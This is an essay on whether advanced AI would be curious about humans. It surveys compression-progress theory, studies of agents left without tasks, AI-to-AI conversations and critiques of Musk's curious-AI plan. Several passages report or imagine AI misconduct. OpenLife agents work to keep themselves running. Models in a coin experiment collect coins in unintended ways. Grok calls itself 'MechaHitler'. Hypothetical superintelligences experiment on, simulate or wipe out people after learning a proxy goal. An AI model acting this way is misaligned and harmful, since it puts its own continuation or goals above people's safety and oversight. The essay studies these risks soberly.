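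A curious machine also has to decide what to study before it knows how much it will learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress on a piece of data predicts more. They track the length of the shortest description from which a computer can reproduce the data within a given number of steps. As the step limit rises, that length drops suddenly at certain points, and each drop represents a discovery. They prove that the chance of a further drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one, and they find the same pattern in three very simple types of computer. A machine following this rule would leave a subject after going long enough without a discovery, whether the subject was the twin primes or human history. The proof concerns single strings of data, though, and a whole field of study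 may behave differently.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also warn that a machine may learn nothing from the things that teach a person, because people and machines differ so much in what they know and how they learn. If so, the fact that many brilliant people love number theory is weak evidence that a brilliant machine would.

### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

Yudkowsky writes in If Anyone Builds It that he raised his objection with Schmidhuber in person after Schmidhuber's talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The objection is easier to judge with numbers. Suppose a device expands a random 128-bit seed into a million bits, using a generator good enough that no feasible calculation can tell the output from coin tosses. A machine reading the output finds no pattern, so it stores all 1,000,000 bits. Then the device displays the seed. If the machine already has the generator program, it can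 replace the million bits with the seed, which saves 1,000,000 − 128 = 999,872 bits.

Studying people would save the machine far fewer bits than this. Schmidhuber estimates that a person's senses take in roughly 100,000 bits a second, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits over a lifetime of three billion seconds. Suppose a machine recorded all of it and understood the person so completely that it could compress the record to nothing. An ordinary processor can produce a billion pseudorandom bits a second, so a device of this kind would save the machine as many bits in about three and a half days. Better cameras would record more bits per person, but the machine could always build more devices.

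The objection works only against a machine with limited computing time. The AI researcher Moshe Looks credits a version of it to Steve Rayhawk, and shows in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* that it fails against a machine with unlimited time. Such a machine would not need to be told the seed, because it could store a short stretch of the output with an instruction to try every possible seed until one fits. Revealing the seed would then save it very few bits. If the machine counts running time in Schmidhuber's way, trying 2¹²⁸ seeds adds about 128 bits to its total, so the reveal saves roughly that much at most, and Looks arrives at a still smaller figure. But the theory is meant for machines that cannot try every seed, and revealing the seed does give them a real saving.

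A machine could build the device itself and still earn the reward if it let a physical process such as radioactive decay pick the seed and kept the result hidden until the end. It would know exactly how the device worked but couldn't predict the output, so the reveal would save it 999,872 bits. If it chose the seed and remembered it, it would earn nothing, because it could predict every bit in advance. An agent that sought information gain would get at most 128 bits from the device even when the seed was hidden, because the seed was the only thing about the output it didn't know.

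Another possible defence for Schmidhuber depends on what counts as an improvement. He insists on testing the old and new methods of compression on the same history, and once the device has displayed the seed, that history includes it. A method that already involved checking for seeds would compress the million bits immediately, without getting any better. The first device would then produce a large reward, because the machine would learn from it to check for seeds, and later devices of the same design would produce none. This defence works if the method is a general procedure that the machine can apply to any history. It fails if the method is just the machine's current summary of what it has seen, since that summary gets shorter with every device.

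The defence answers the objection about a single repetitive device, but it doesn't give the machine a reason to be interested in people. The machine could automatically produce generators of ever stranger designs and work out the pattern behind each one. Of the formal accounts of curiosity, this one comes closest to predicting a retreat into artificial worlds, though those worlds might contain nothing that a person would recognize as a landscape or a story.

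Looks proposes weighting data by importance, so that compressing a book or a face counts and compressing a pseudorandom sequence does not. He thinks human curiosity already works this way, since people find faces and relationships interesting partly because they matter to them for other reasons. The fix is sensible, but it means the machine's interest in people comes from weights its designers chose. Anyone who set out to build a very curious AI, as Elon Musk has proposed, would also have to choose what its curiosity should count.

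### Would every capable mind be curious?

In all of these designs, somebody gives the machine curiosity. In "Curiosity Isn't Convergent," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that curiosity doesn't come with intelligence, though those who expect any advanced AI to love mathematics or find people fascinating often assume it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that every capable mind has to investigate things, because one that never looked into anything strange would miss important facts and might be killed by something it ignored. But they argue that a mind could investigate by calculating the value of information, without delighting in discovery. The usual objection is that nobody can calculate the value of, say, digging up an odd patch of ground that turns out to hide treasure. They reply that a mind could notice that apparently pointless investigation sometimes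 turns up something useful and adopt a policy for when to investigate. It might always look into a squawking noise in the bathroom, check discoloured soil only when that takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results come in.

They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to investigation. For a long time people were satisfied that Thor caused lightning, and students today are often bored by the correct explanation, which is far more useful. A mind that already investigated well would have no reason to add the feeling of curiosity. Similarly, people open car doors because they want to get into cars, and it would be strange to wish for a drug that made opening car doors delightful.

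Their argument also applies to boredom, which many writers expect to drive an AI away from people. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use a million years and a whole galaxy to try every plausible recipe, then eat the best one over and over until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring but wouldn't care.

The best objection comes from Schmidhuber's 2008 paper. He agrees that a general enough learner would discover for itself whether curiosity was useful. But a real machine computes at a limited speed, so the discovery might take far too long, especially when the results it is rewarded for are rare. He concludes that designers should build curiosity in from the start. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that the computation needed to find the most informative plan grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.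 Burda and colleagues' maze is a small example of the problem. Before they added the television, agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also had curiosity typically learned to reach it every time.

This is strong evidence that limited machines need some habit of exploring that doesn't depend on calculating every benefit. It isn't evidence that they must value discovery for its own sake, since a machine can explore simply as a policy. But AI training reinforces whatever works at the time, and a habit that works during training can become something the system wants. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, "just like humans did".

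They add that an AI with an initial drive for curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's own point about Gandhi and the pill, that a mind protects its final goals. If that is right, a machine would replace its curiosity only if it wanted discoveries for the sake of something else. So whether an AI's curiosity lasts depends on whether training made it a final goal or a means, and greater intelligence would not determine which.

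Present systems may not have curiosity in any of the formal senses. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that agents built on language models explore by chance. Such an agent can try many answers, search documents and take notes, but the model inside it stays fixed while it works. To count as curious in the paper's sense, an agent would have to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it sees, choose actions for what it expects to learn, and keep what it has learned. Open-ended curiosity would also require it to choose its own questions. The paper leaves open whether a model might do some of this internally as it reads its own growing record of a task. If the argument is right, a chatbot that keeps returning to a favourite subject is probably not following a drive to learn about it. The preference would have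 to come from elsewhere, such as the human writing in its training data or the character its developers trained it to have.

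## What do present AI systems turn to when nobody gives them a task?

A language model could have favourite subjects without being curious in any formal sense. Researchers can look for them in a task-free setting, where the model can act but nobody gives it a task. Since 2025, several groups have run such experiments on agents, which are language models that run in a loop and can use tools. Some agents wrote about their own nature, some invented projects, and others reread the files available to them or waited for instructions. Mathematics came up mostly as a tool or a metaphor.

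### Ten cycles and no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six leading models of that year in 18 runs, three per model, each lasting ten cycles. A prompt told the model that it was an agent "designed for continuous exploration", that it had no external task and that it could do what it wanted. At the end of each cycle the model wrote a private note, which it read at the start of the next. It could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly, but it could not act on the outside world.

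Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. In some, the agent set itself a project and worked through it; in others, it ran experiments on its own thinking; and in the rest, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. The table shows how many of each model's three runs fell into each group.

| Model | Built a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophized about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
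| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one of the project runs, the o3 agent chose to study ant colonies. Ants find short routes by following scent trails that other ants strengthen, and programmers have copied this method to find good routes through networks. The agent proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes. It worked out some of the math on a toy example with two paths, then wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so it reasoned through the code and found four bugs. A GPT-5 agent spent its time on a system for organizing personal knowledge.

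The agents that experimented on themselves were less practical. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability, but it began by reading its notes about itself. It concluded that it could not foresee its exact actions and decided to predict only what type of action it would take.

One Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, then moved on to the Game of Life and Gödel's theorems. It reached the kind of mathematics that Dyson thought could occupy a great mind forever, but it used all these topics as comparisons for itself. When the operator questioned the link to Gödel, the agent conceded that it tended towards "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to theories of consciousness.

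In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent's main subject was itself. The models differed in how much interest they showed in the operator, the only human they could reach. Sonnet 4 sent the operator about eight messages per run on average, and o3 sent fewer than one.

Szeider ran each model only three times, and the runs are less independent than they seem because he used a low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and at a low setting a model will often take a similar path each time it starts from the same prompt. Even so, Grok 4 produced three different kinds of run with the temperature at zero.

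Ten cycles is also a short time. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) kept six agents running for about twelve weeks with internet access. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on the small open model Gemma 4. Nobody assigned them tasks, but every call to the model cost money, and an agent that used up its budget would stop for good.

One agent wrote essays and a blog, another composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third made animations of artificial-life simulations out of text characters. They also tried to stay in operation by looking for ways to earn money, keeping records of which contacts they could trust, and setting up a scheme for vouching for each other's identity. The essay writer collected its work into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5. None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs, so the researchers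 began paying an allowance of $15 a day.

These agents attended to people partly because they needed buyers and helpers. An agent with instrumental goals would be expected to do the same, but here the researchers had designed the agents to need people.

### Agents with files to read

Szeider's agents could look only at their own notes. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put agents in a folder of records from one of four invented public services: a city allocating part of its budget, a hospital planning its wards, a college assembling its course catalogue and a municipality monitoring its waterways. The files contained unfinished work that an agent could do, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data.

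Kozachek and Srivastava ran each of ten models 15 times with each of four prompts on each service, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts were open: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

Under the open prompts, agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Kozachek and Srivastava class 80.3 per cent of the open runs as idle, meaning that the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time, though idle agents were often active. Over all 2,400 runs, agents used 27.3 per cent of their turns to reread files. The files changed only when the agent changed them, so an agent that sought information in the formal sense would have had no reason to reread them.

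The explicit request for a summary reversed the pattern. Agents then produced something in 86 per cent of runs, but only half of them read the records they were supposed to summarize.

For comparison, Kozachek and Srivastava used 1,000 runs of the same ten models in a nearly empty sandbox. Under the open prompts, 16.0 per cent of those runs produced something. The difference from 18.7 per cent could easily be chance, so having real-looking work available made these models little or no more likely to do any. It did make them more likely to write in their reasoning that they needed an instruction, which happened in 32.4 per cent of the open runs with records and 1.2 per cent of those in the sandbox. The software gave them no way to ask anyone.

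These agents gave nearly all their attention to human affairs, such as hospital staffing and city budgets. This is poor evidence that they found people interesting, because the folder held little about other subjects.

Most of the ten models were also small or old. Four have 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) or fewer, which is very small by 2026 standards, and several others are cut-down versions of larger models. Apertus 8B produced something in 90 per cent of its open runs, but most of it was boilerplate. The strongest of the ten was probably Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025 and produced something in 32.2 per cent of its open runs.

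A later test suggests that much of the idleness comes from the models being weak. Kozachek and Srivastava added the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5. It worked on at least one unfinished task in 87 per cent of its runs, while the other nine models did so in about 3 per cent. In 35 per cent of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records, which none of the other models did.

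More capable models may make the opposite mistake of acting when they should ask. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" when agents were partway through text-based simulations of household chores, science exercises and online shopping. The instructions allowed the model to ask what it was meant to do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3 per cent of its responses in the household simulation, 94.6 per cent in the shopping simulation and 36.7 per cent in the science exercises.

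In the household game, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when there was an obvious next step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but in 28.9 per cent when there was still a choice to make. An agent in a folder of records, by contrast, may find nothing more obvious to do than open another file.

### Machines talking to machines

Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would be mostly interested in other AIs. Researchers can connect models to each other and see what they talk about. The best-known result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card (a report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4, which describes what happened when Anthropic connected two copies of the model and told them something like "You have complete freedom".

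In 90 to 100 per cent of these conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They grew warmer and more grateful to each other. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, rows of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns, and "consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. In one conversation, a spiral emoji appeared 2,725 times.

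Anthropic called the end point a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a condition that a system tends to fall into from many starting points. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. The state also appeared in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests in which the model had a specific task or role, so the open prompt was not the only cause.

Part of the effect came from making the copies keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation whenever they liked, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually hadn't reached the spiritual stage. The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy slightly amplifies the other's tendencies, so a small bias grows over many turns. That would explain how a mild starting bias could lead to such strange conversations.

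Other models settle into different patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models from several companies debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on each of 20 controversial social and policy topics. They represented each reply as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and subtracted the effect of the topic. The debates started close together, but each model's debates ended in a separate region. The results were similar when they asked the copies to discuss the topic without assigning them sides.

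Ko and Geiping also had another model score the style of the replies. Grok 4.1 disagreed the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the most remarks about the conversation itself, and models paired with it began to do so too. Ko and Geiping assigned the topics, so their results concern how models talk, not what they would choose to talk about. The results do suggest that each model's behavior in long conversations is fairly consistent, and that a partner can change it but rarely eliminate it.

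A company's newer models don't always keep the habits of its older ones. According to the online summary *Section 7*, Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview that half of the model's conversations with itself centred on uncertainty rather than consciousness, and that 55 per cent ended in "coherent meta-loops" instead of emoji or bliss.

A much larger sample comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post and people may only watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 122,438 posts from about the network's first five days. The main themes were the agents' identity and consciousness, tools and infrastructure, markets, running the community, security, and helping humans.

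Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, studied 361,605 posts from 47,379 agents over 23 days. They grouped the English posts into 733 topics and sorted the topics by whom or what they concerned. Posts about outside subjects made up 62.9 per cent of the total, posts about AI itself made up 21.3 per cent, and posts about humans or relations between humans and AIs made up the remaining 15.8 per cent. Only 10.4 per cent of the topics were about AI itself, so those topics averaged about twice as many posts as topics overall.

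Posts on outside subjects can still be close to human affairs. Economy and finance made up 22.8 per cent of substantive posts, and Dube and colleagues counted nearly nine-tenths of these as outside subjects, though markets consist of people buying and selling. Science and technology made up 28.0 per cent. In a sample of 300 posts that the team read by hand, those on science and technology were mostly about AI, agents and cryptocurrency.

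Dube and colleagues then looked at the text that the agents' software feeds to the model before each post or comment. For one representative agent, this text was about 25,300 tokens, or fragments of words. A typical post that the agent might reply to has about 200 tokens, less than 0.8 per cent of the total. The rest included instructions for using tools, reminders to vote and comment, and files giving the agent a name and a personality. One of those files contained the sentence "You're becoming someone", and another passage described the agent as waking up fresh each session with only its files for a memory. Dube and colleagues conclude that this text largely determined what agents posted, including their many anxious posts about memory and existence.

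That is plausible, and it fits where the talk of AI was concentrated. Nearly half of the posts on community life were about the agents themselves, compared with only 1.4 per cent of those on lifestyle and wellness. But the team inspected one agent's files and did not test whether changing them would change its posts. People also influenced what appeared. Dube and colleagues cite another study that found signs of human influence on 54.8 per cent of the agents. In that study, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments.

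### Choosing from a list

In an open conversation, a model has to come up with its own subject, and it may keep returning to one because that is the easiest thing to talk about with another AI. Researchers can also ask a model to choose between tasks. Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks that varied in subject, type, difficulty and likely effect on the world, and told it to carry out whichever it preferred. The model strongly avoided harmful tasks, slightly favoured easy ones, and liked being told to do anything it wanted. It showed no consistent preference among subjects.

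The model that discussed consciousness in almost every free conversation showed no general preference for any field when choosing from a list. Its highest-rated tasks included a monologue by a time traveller, a design for a cheap water filter for disaster areas, and an imaginary deep-sea creature.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, covering 20 models from ten companies. The models had to do the tasks they chose, which Wang and colleagues regard as better evidence than asking them what they like. In one experiment, a model saw two questions and answered the one it preferred. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer website Quora.

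The models had surprisingly similar preferences. They favoured explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and avoided making ethical judgements and recommending products. They avoided questions with unwelcome honest answers even more strongly. But they favoured questions from people who sounded distressed, so they don't seem to lack interest in people. In a separate experiment with tasks from real occupations, work from professional, scientific and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest.

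Wang and colleagues gave models free time to write whatever they wanted, then worked backwards to questions that would draw out similar writing. Models preferred these "leisure" questions by a wide margin, and nearly every model chose them over every kind of question that people had written. This is good evidence that what a model writes when left alone reflects a more general leaning. But some of the preference may be for the wording, because models wrote the leisure questions and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions.

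Newer system cards report preferences for kinds of work more than for subjects. According to the online summary *Task Preferences*, Anthropic compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs for Claude Mythos Preview. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted whether a model would choose it. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model in the comparison, and it was the first to clearly prefer tasks that let it explore on its own.

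Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tried to weigh a model's liking for some content against a reward. They told the model almost nothing beyond "You are an AI agent reading letters" and let it earn coins. Some models refused to take part, and others found ways to collect coins that the experimenters had not intended. Tagliabue and Dung concede that in some cases the models may have chosen more coins over fewer without considering what the letters contained. They present the work as a proof of concept.

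Asking a model directly is even less reliable. The online commentary *fable and mythos model welfare* notes that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, is very sceptical of its own reports about its inner states.

### Training text, prompts and the habits of an assistant

Language models learn from human writing, which includes centuries of philosophy about the mind and many stories in which a machine becomes conscious and wonders what it is. A model cast as an AI alone with its thoughts therefore has many examples to follow. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for his agents' self-examination. Dube and colleagues explain the anxious posts on Moltbook similarly, since people have written a great deal about death, dependence and losing their memory.

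This explains why a model can philosophize about itself, but not why only some models do. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 presumably learned from broadly similar text, yet GPT-5 built projects in all three of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote about its own nature in all three.

The prompt also explains some of this behavior. Szeider told his agents that they "exist in cycles", that their notes were private messages to themselves, and that they had to choose what to explore. These instructions already encourage an agent to think about its own existence. Both his experiment and Kozachek and Srivastava's included Claude Sonnet 4, which allows a rough comparison. With Szeider's prompt and no files, the model studied itself in every run. With a short prompt and a folder of records, it typically read each file once. When it produced anything, it usually wrote a single summary and stopped.

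Small changes of wording can matter too. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their open prompts for two of the smaller models, with ten runs for each version. In the college scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60 per cent of runs with "Do what you want.", and in 0 and 100 per cent of runs with two rewordings that meant the same thing. The overall character of each model's output stayed the same, however. Llama 3.1 8B still produced boilerplate, and Qwen still produced little text, most of it accurate.

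The biggest prompt change was in OpenLife. The software's standard instructions described the agent as a "personal assistant" with no independent goals and discouraged it from speaking unless addressed. In the first weeks, the agents mostly reacted to messages from people or from each other. In late April 2026, Masumori and colleagues removed those instructions and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages the agents sent on their own initiative then rose steeply. The researchers made several other changes during the experiment, and they say they cannot separate behaviour that emerged by itself from the effect of the new description.

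The remaining explanation is that these models were trained to be assistants. After a model has learned from text, its developers train it further to be useful to whoever is talking to it. A model trained this way would probably look for a user, or invent work when it has none. This fits the small models that wrote that they needed an instruction, as well as GPT-5 and o3, which gave themselves projects with goals, versions and finished products. It may also explain the Claude conversations, since two polite assistants with no user to bring them a problem have little to do except encourage each other.

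Each company trains its assistant differently, so this explanation also accounts for differences between models that learned from similar text. But developers did not necessarily choose the results. Anthropic, for example, did not set out to produce spiritual bliss. Wang and colleagues found that models choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task is tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, even though training often rewards them for doing tedious work. The researchers regard many of the preferences they measured as side effects that training objectives do not easily explain.

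The evidence seems to me strongest for a mixture of three explanations, in which human writing gives the model a range of things it might do, assistant training makes some of them more likely, and the prompt and surroundings determine much of what happens in a given run. None of the three requires the model to be bored with people or drawn to abstract truth. These studies did not test this mixture properly. A better experiment would give one model the same open prompt before and after its assistant training.

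### From these systems to far more capable ones

The results are weak evidence against the idea that a taste for mathematics comes automatically with intelligence. GPT-5 and o3 were very good at mathematics by the standards of 2025, but when they were free to do anything, they designed a note-keeping system and an algorithm based on ants. Someone who expects a superintelligence to love number theory can fairly reply that these models were nowhere near superintelligent, but then the results don't support that prediction either.

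The subjects today's models turn to are not a reliable guide to what advanced AI will turn to. In mid-2025, someone extrapolating from Claude Opus 4 might have forecast that advanced AIs would spend their time together meditating. By 2026, conversations between copies of a stronger Claude model centred on something else and ended differently.

Among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues studied, the more capable ones had stronger and more consistent preferences, with fewer cases of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If this trend continues, the wording of a prompt may matter less for future systems than it did for the small models that Kozachek and Srivastava tested. But these stronger preferences could be for any subject, including people.

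The settings also differ from the situation that worries people, in which a far more capable system might run for years, control money and machines, and go on learning. Most of the agents ran for a few dozen turns under observation, with little or no power to affect anything. One of Szeider's Opus agents remarked at the start that it was part of an experiment. OpenLife comes closest to the conditions people worry about, and its agents spent much of their effort on staying in operation.

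Even a perfect record of what a model does when it has no task would leave out much of what matters. Present systems spend nearly all their time on work that people give them, so users direct most of their attention. A subject that a model returns to when idle also need not be a final goal, just as primes were not a final goal for the number theorist. Claude Opus 4's conversations about cosmic unity do not show what it would do if it had to choose between that subject and a person's safety.

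The prediction about interest would gain support if models from different companies, trained in different ways, moved towards the same subject as they became more capable, since that would suggest that capability itself caused the shift. Wang and colleagues saw something slightly similar in the experiment on occupations, where stronger models tended to agree with other stronger models and weaker models with weaker ones. But the models in each group may have had similar training data and methods, and the stronger ones agreed on which jobs to take, not on leaving human work behind.

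## Would an advanced AI find humans worth attending to?

An AI that chose its own work might attend to people because it found them interesting, or because it couldn't achieve its goals without dealing with them. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023, hopes an AI's interest in people will also keep them safe.

### Musk's plan for a curious AI

Musk gave an early version of the argument in April 2023, in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. He said he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He thought such an AI would probably not wipe people out, because it would want to understand the universe and humans are "an interesting part" of it. According to Man of Many, he compared this with the way people protect chimpanzees.

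Elon Musk presented xAI in July 2023. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes his criticism of the main alternative, teaching an AI to be good. Musk said that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to ask whose morality, and that an AI taught to be good might flip into the opposite.

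He explained the argument more fully in February 2026, when Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast. It goes roughly like this:

1. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and its AI, Grok, should adopt that mission.
2. Nothing can understand the universe without existing and being curious, so Grok would want intelligence to survive and spread.
3. One thing a curious AI would want to know is where humanity will go, so Grok would want humanity to continue.
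4. Eliminating humanity would yield only a very small number of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would lose the chance to see how people develop.

Musk's own plans make the fourth step look plausible. Earlier in the interview he imagined launching a billion to 10 billion tons of AI satellites a year from the Moon. All the human bodies on Earth weigh about 400 million tonnes, so even the lower figure would match their weight every five months. But Musk leaves out the land, water and electricity people use, which would be worth far more to a machine than their bodies. The fourth step also has little to do with curiosity, because even an AI with only a slight kindness towards people might spare them if doing so took few resources.

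Musk doesn't guarantee any of this. He told Patel that these are "only probabilities", and that people will not control something vastly more intelligent than they are. Népszava's *Elon Musk*, a Hungarian newspaper article from July 2026, reports that he earlier put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent and did not withdraw the estimate in a new interview.

### More interesting than rocks

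Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk answered that they are more interesting than rocks. Patel said humans might still be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that an AI would want variety as well as quantity, so many copies of the same robot would be a poor replacement for humanity.

This is a good answer to anyone who expects a curious AI to fill the world with identical machines. But Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot and keep humans as well. Variety is also a weak reason to keep many people. If the ten-billionth identical robot would teach the AI almost nothing, the eight-billionth person might not teach it much either. People differ more than robots from one factory do, but a few thousand people would preserve a lot of the variety. Geneticists, similarly, keep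 tens of thousands of fruit fly strains without trying to have as many flies as possible.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes an objection similar to Patel's. He suspects that after spending a thousand years on human flourishing, an AI would find sentient lizard-people more interesting than humans. He also doubts that an AI would be curious about the same parts of us as we are. It might find food culture a boring product of a few taste receptors but fingerprints endlessly complex, and then feed everyone sludge and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

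In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious or have a drive like fascination. If it did have such a drive, they argue, it could build other minds to study, and for almost any set of tastes the most fascinating possible mind would not be human. *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their online notes for the book, makes the general claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

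The rule is probably right, but it does not show that a curious AI would lose interest in people. Something can be worth studying without being the most interesting thing possible, and most astronomers don't work on the strangest object in the sky. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection is decisive against an AI that puts all its resources into whatever interests it most. An AI that valued variety, as Musk hopes Grok will, could still study people among other things. So the objections by Patel, Alexander, and Yudkowsky and Soares show that curiosity would not guarantee an interest in humans, but they don't rule one out.

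Patel also tested Musk's argument against how people treat chimpanzees, saying that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't expanding the chimpanzees' range. Musk answered that people have created protected zones for chimpanzees and chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether this was the best outcome humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilization, and that Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are probably the closest thing to a good future.

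By then Musk was no longer relying on curiosity. Banks's Minds are fond of people, and Musk said he would remind Grok "that's your daddy". An AI fond of people would be a reason for optimism, but xAI would have to give it that fondness in addition to a desire to understand the universe.

### What a curious AI might do with people

Interest in chimpanzees has not always been good for them. For decades, American laboratories infected them with hepatitis because their bodies are so similar to ours, and the US National Institutes of Health ended its support for invasive research on them only in 2015. Alexander makes the same point about fruit flies, which seldom benefit from scientists' curiosity about them.

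He suggests that an AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing. It might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks and poke at them to see what happens. Shin recalls a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it tortures for eternity. If these objections are right, the AI's interest in people would not keep them safe.

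An AI's interest in people could also run out. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that scientists have occasionally set up colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat struggles before it drowns. Schmidhuber expects his curious machines to lose interest in the same way. An AI might still be intensely interested in people for a time, but any protection that depended on that interest would end with it.

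Even a lasting interest in humans might not require living people. Alexander suggests that an AI could dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles, and run simulations from then on. If it took less computing power, the simulated people could be very crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than a set of preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporize the originals, and eventually lose interest in the copies too.

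How much this threatens people depends on what the AI wants to know. If it wanted general principles of intelligent life, crude simulations would be enough, although it might occasionally need to check them against real people. If it wanted to see what becomes of humanity, as Musk imagines, it would have to watch humanity itself. But an AI that cared only about certainty could make humanity's future certain by killing everyone. An agent that sought information in the formal sense would learn little by doing this, because it could predict the result.

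Developers may not be able to tell in advance which kind of AI they have trained. In one of Alexander's examples, trainers reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it discovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. But it has learned to want complete knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it empties the solar system, because it can then be sure it knows everything about it. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and might ban people from having children because children would complicate matters.

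In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to build exact desires into an AI. Their example is Grok, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. One chatbot's bad episode is limited evidence about a superintelligence, but it shows that a company can ask for truth-seeking and get something else. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a superintelligence that cared above all about truth would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

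Alexander thinks this problem affects every AI company, not just xAI, but he sees a special disadvantage in starting with curiosity. If Musk built an AI to follow orders, he could order it to be maximally curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. He would have no way to do that with an AI built to be maximally curious from the start.

### Humans as relics

An AI might value people as part of its own history, even if it found them dull. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely and don't find it comforting. They suggest on the web page about fascination that the AI might preserve human brains "in amber" or keep a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged, and that it might occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting.

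A collector's interest can even be fatal. In June 1844, men on the Icelandic island of Eldey killed the last known breeding pair of great auks because a merchant wanted specimens. Collectors valued the birds more as they became rare, and a stuffed auk was much easier to keep than a live one. An AI that wanted a record of humanity would likewise find it easier to store the record than to leave cities and farms in place. Under this objection, too, the AI would care about humans, but that would not keep them safe.

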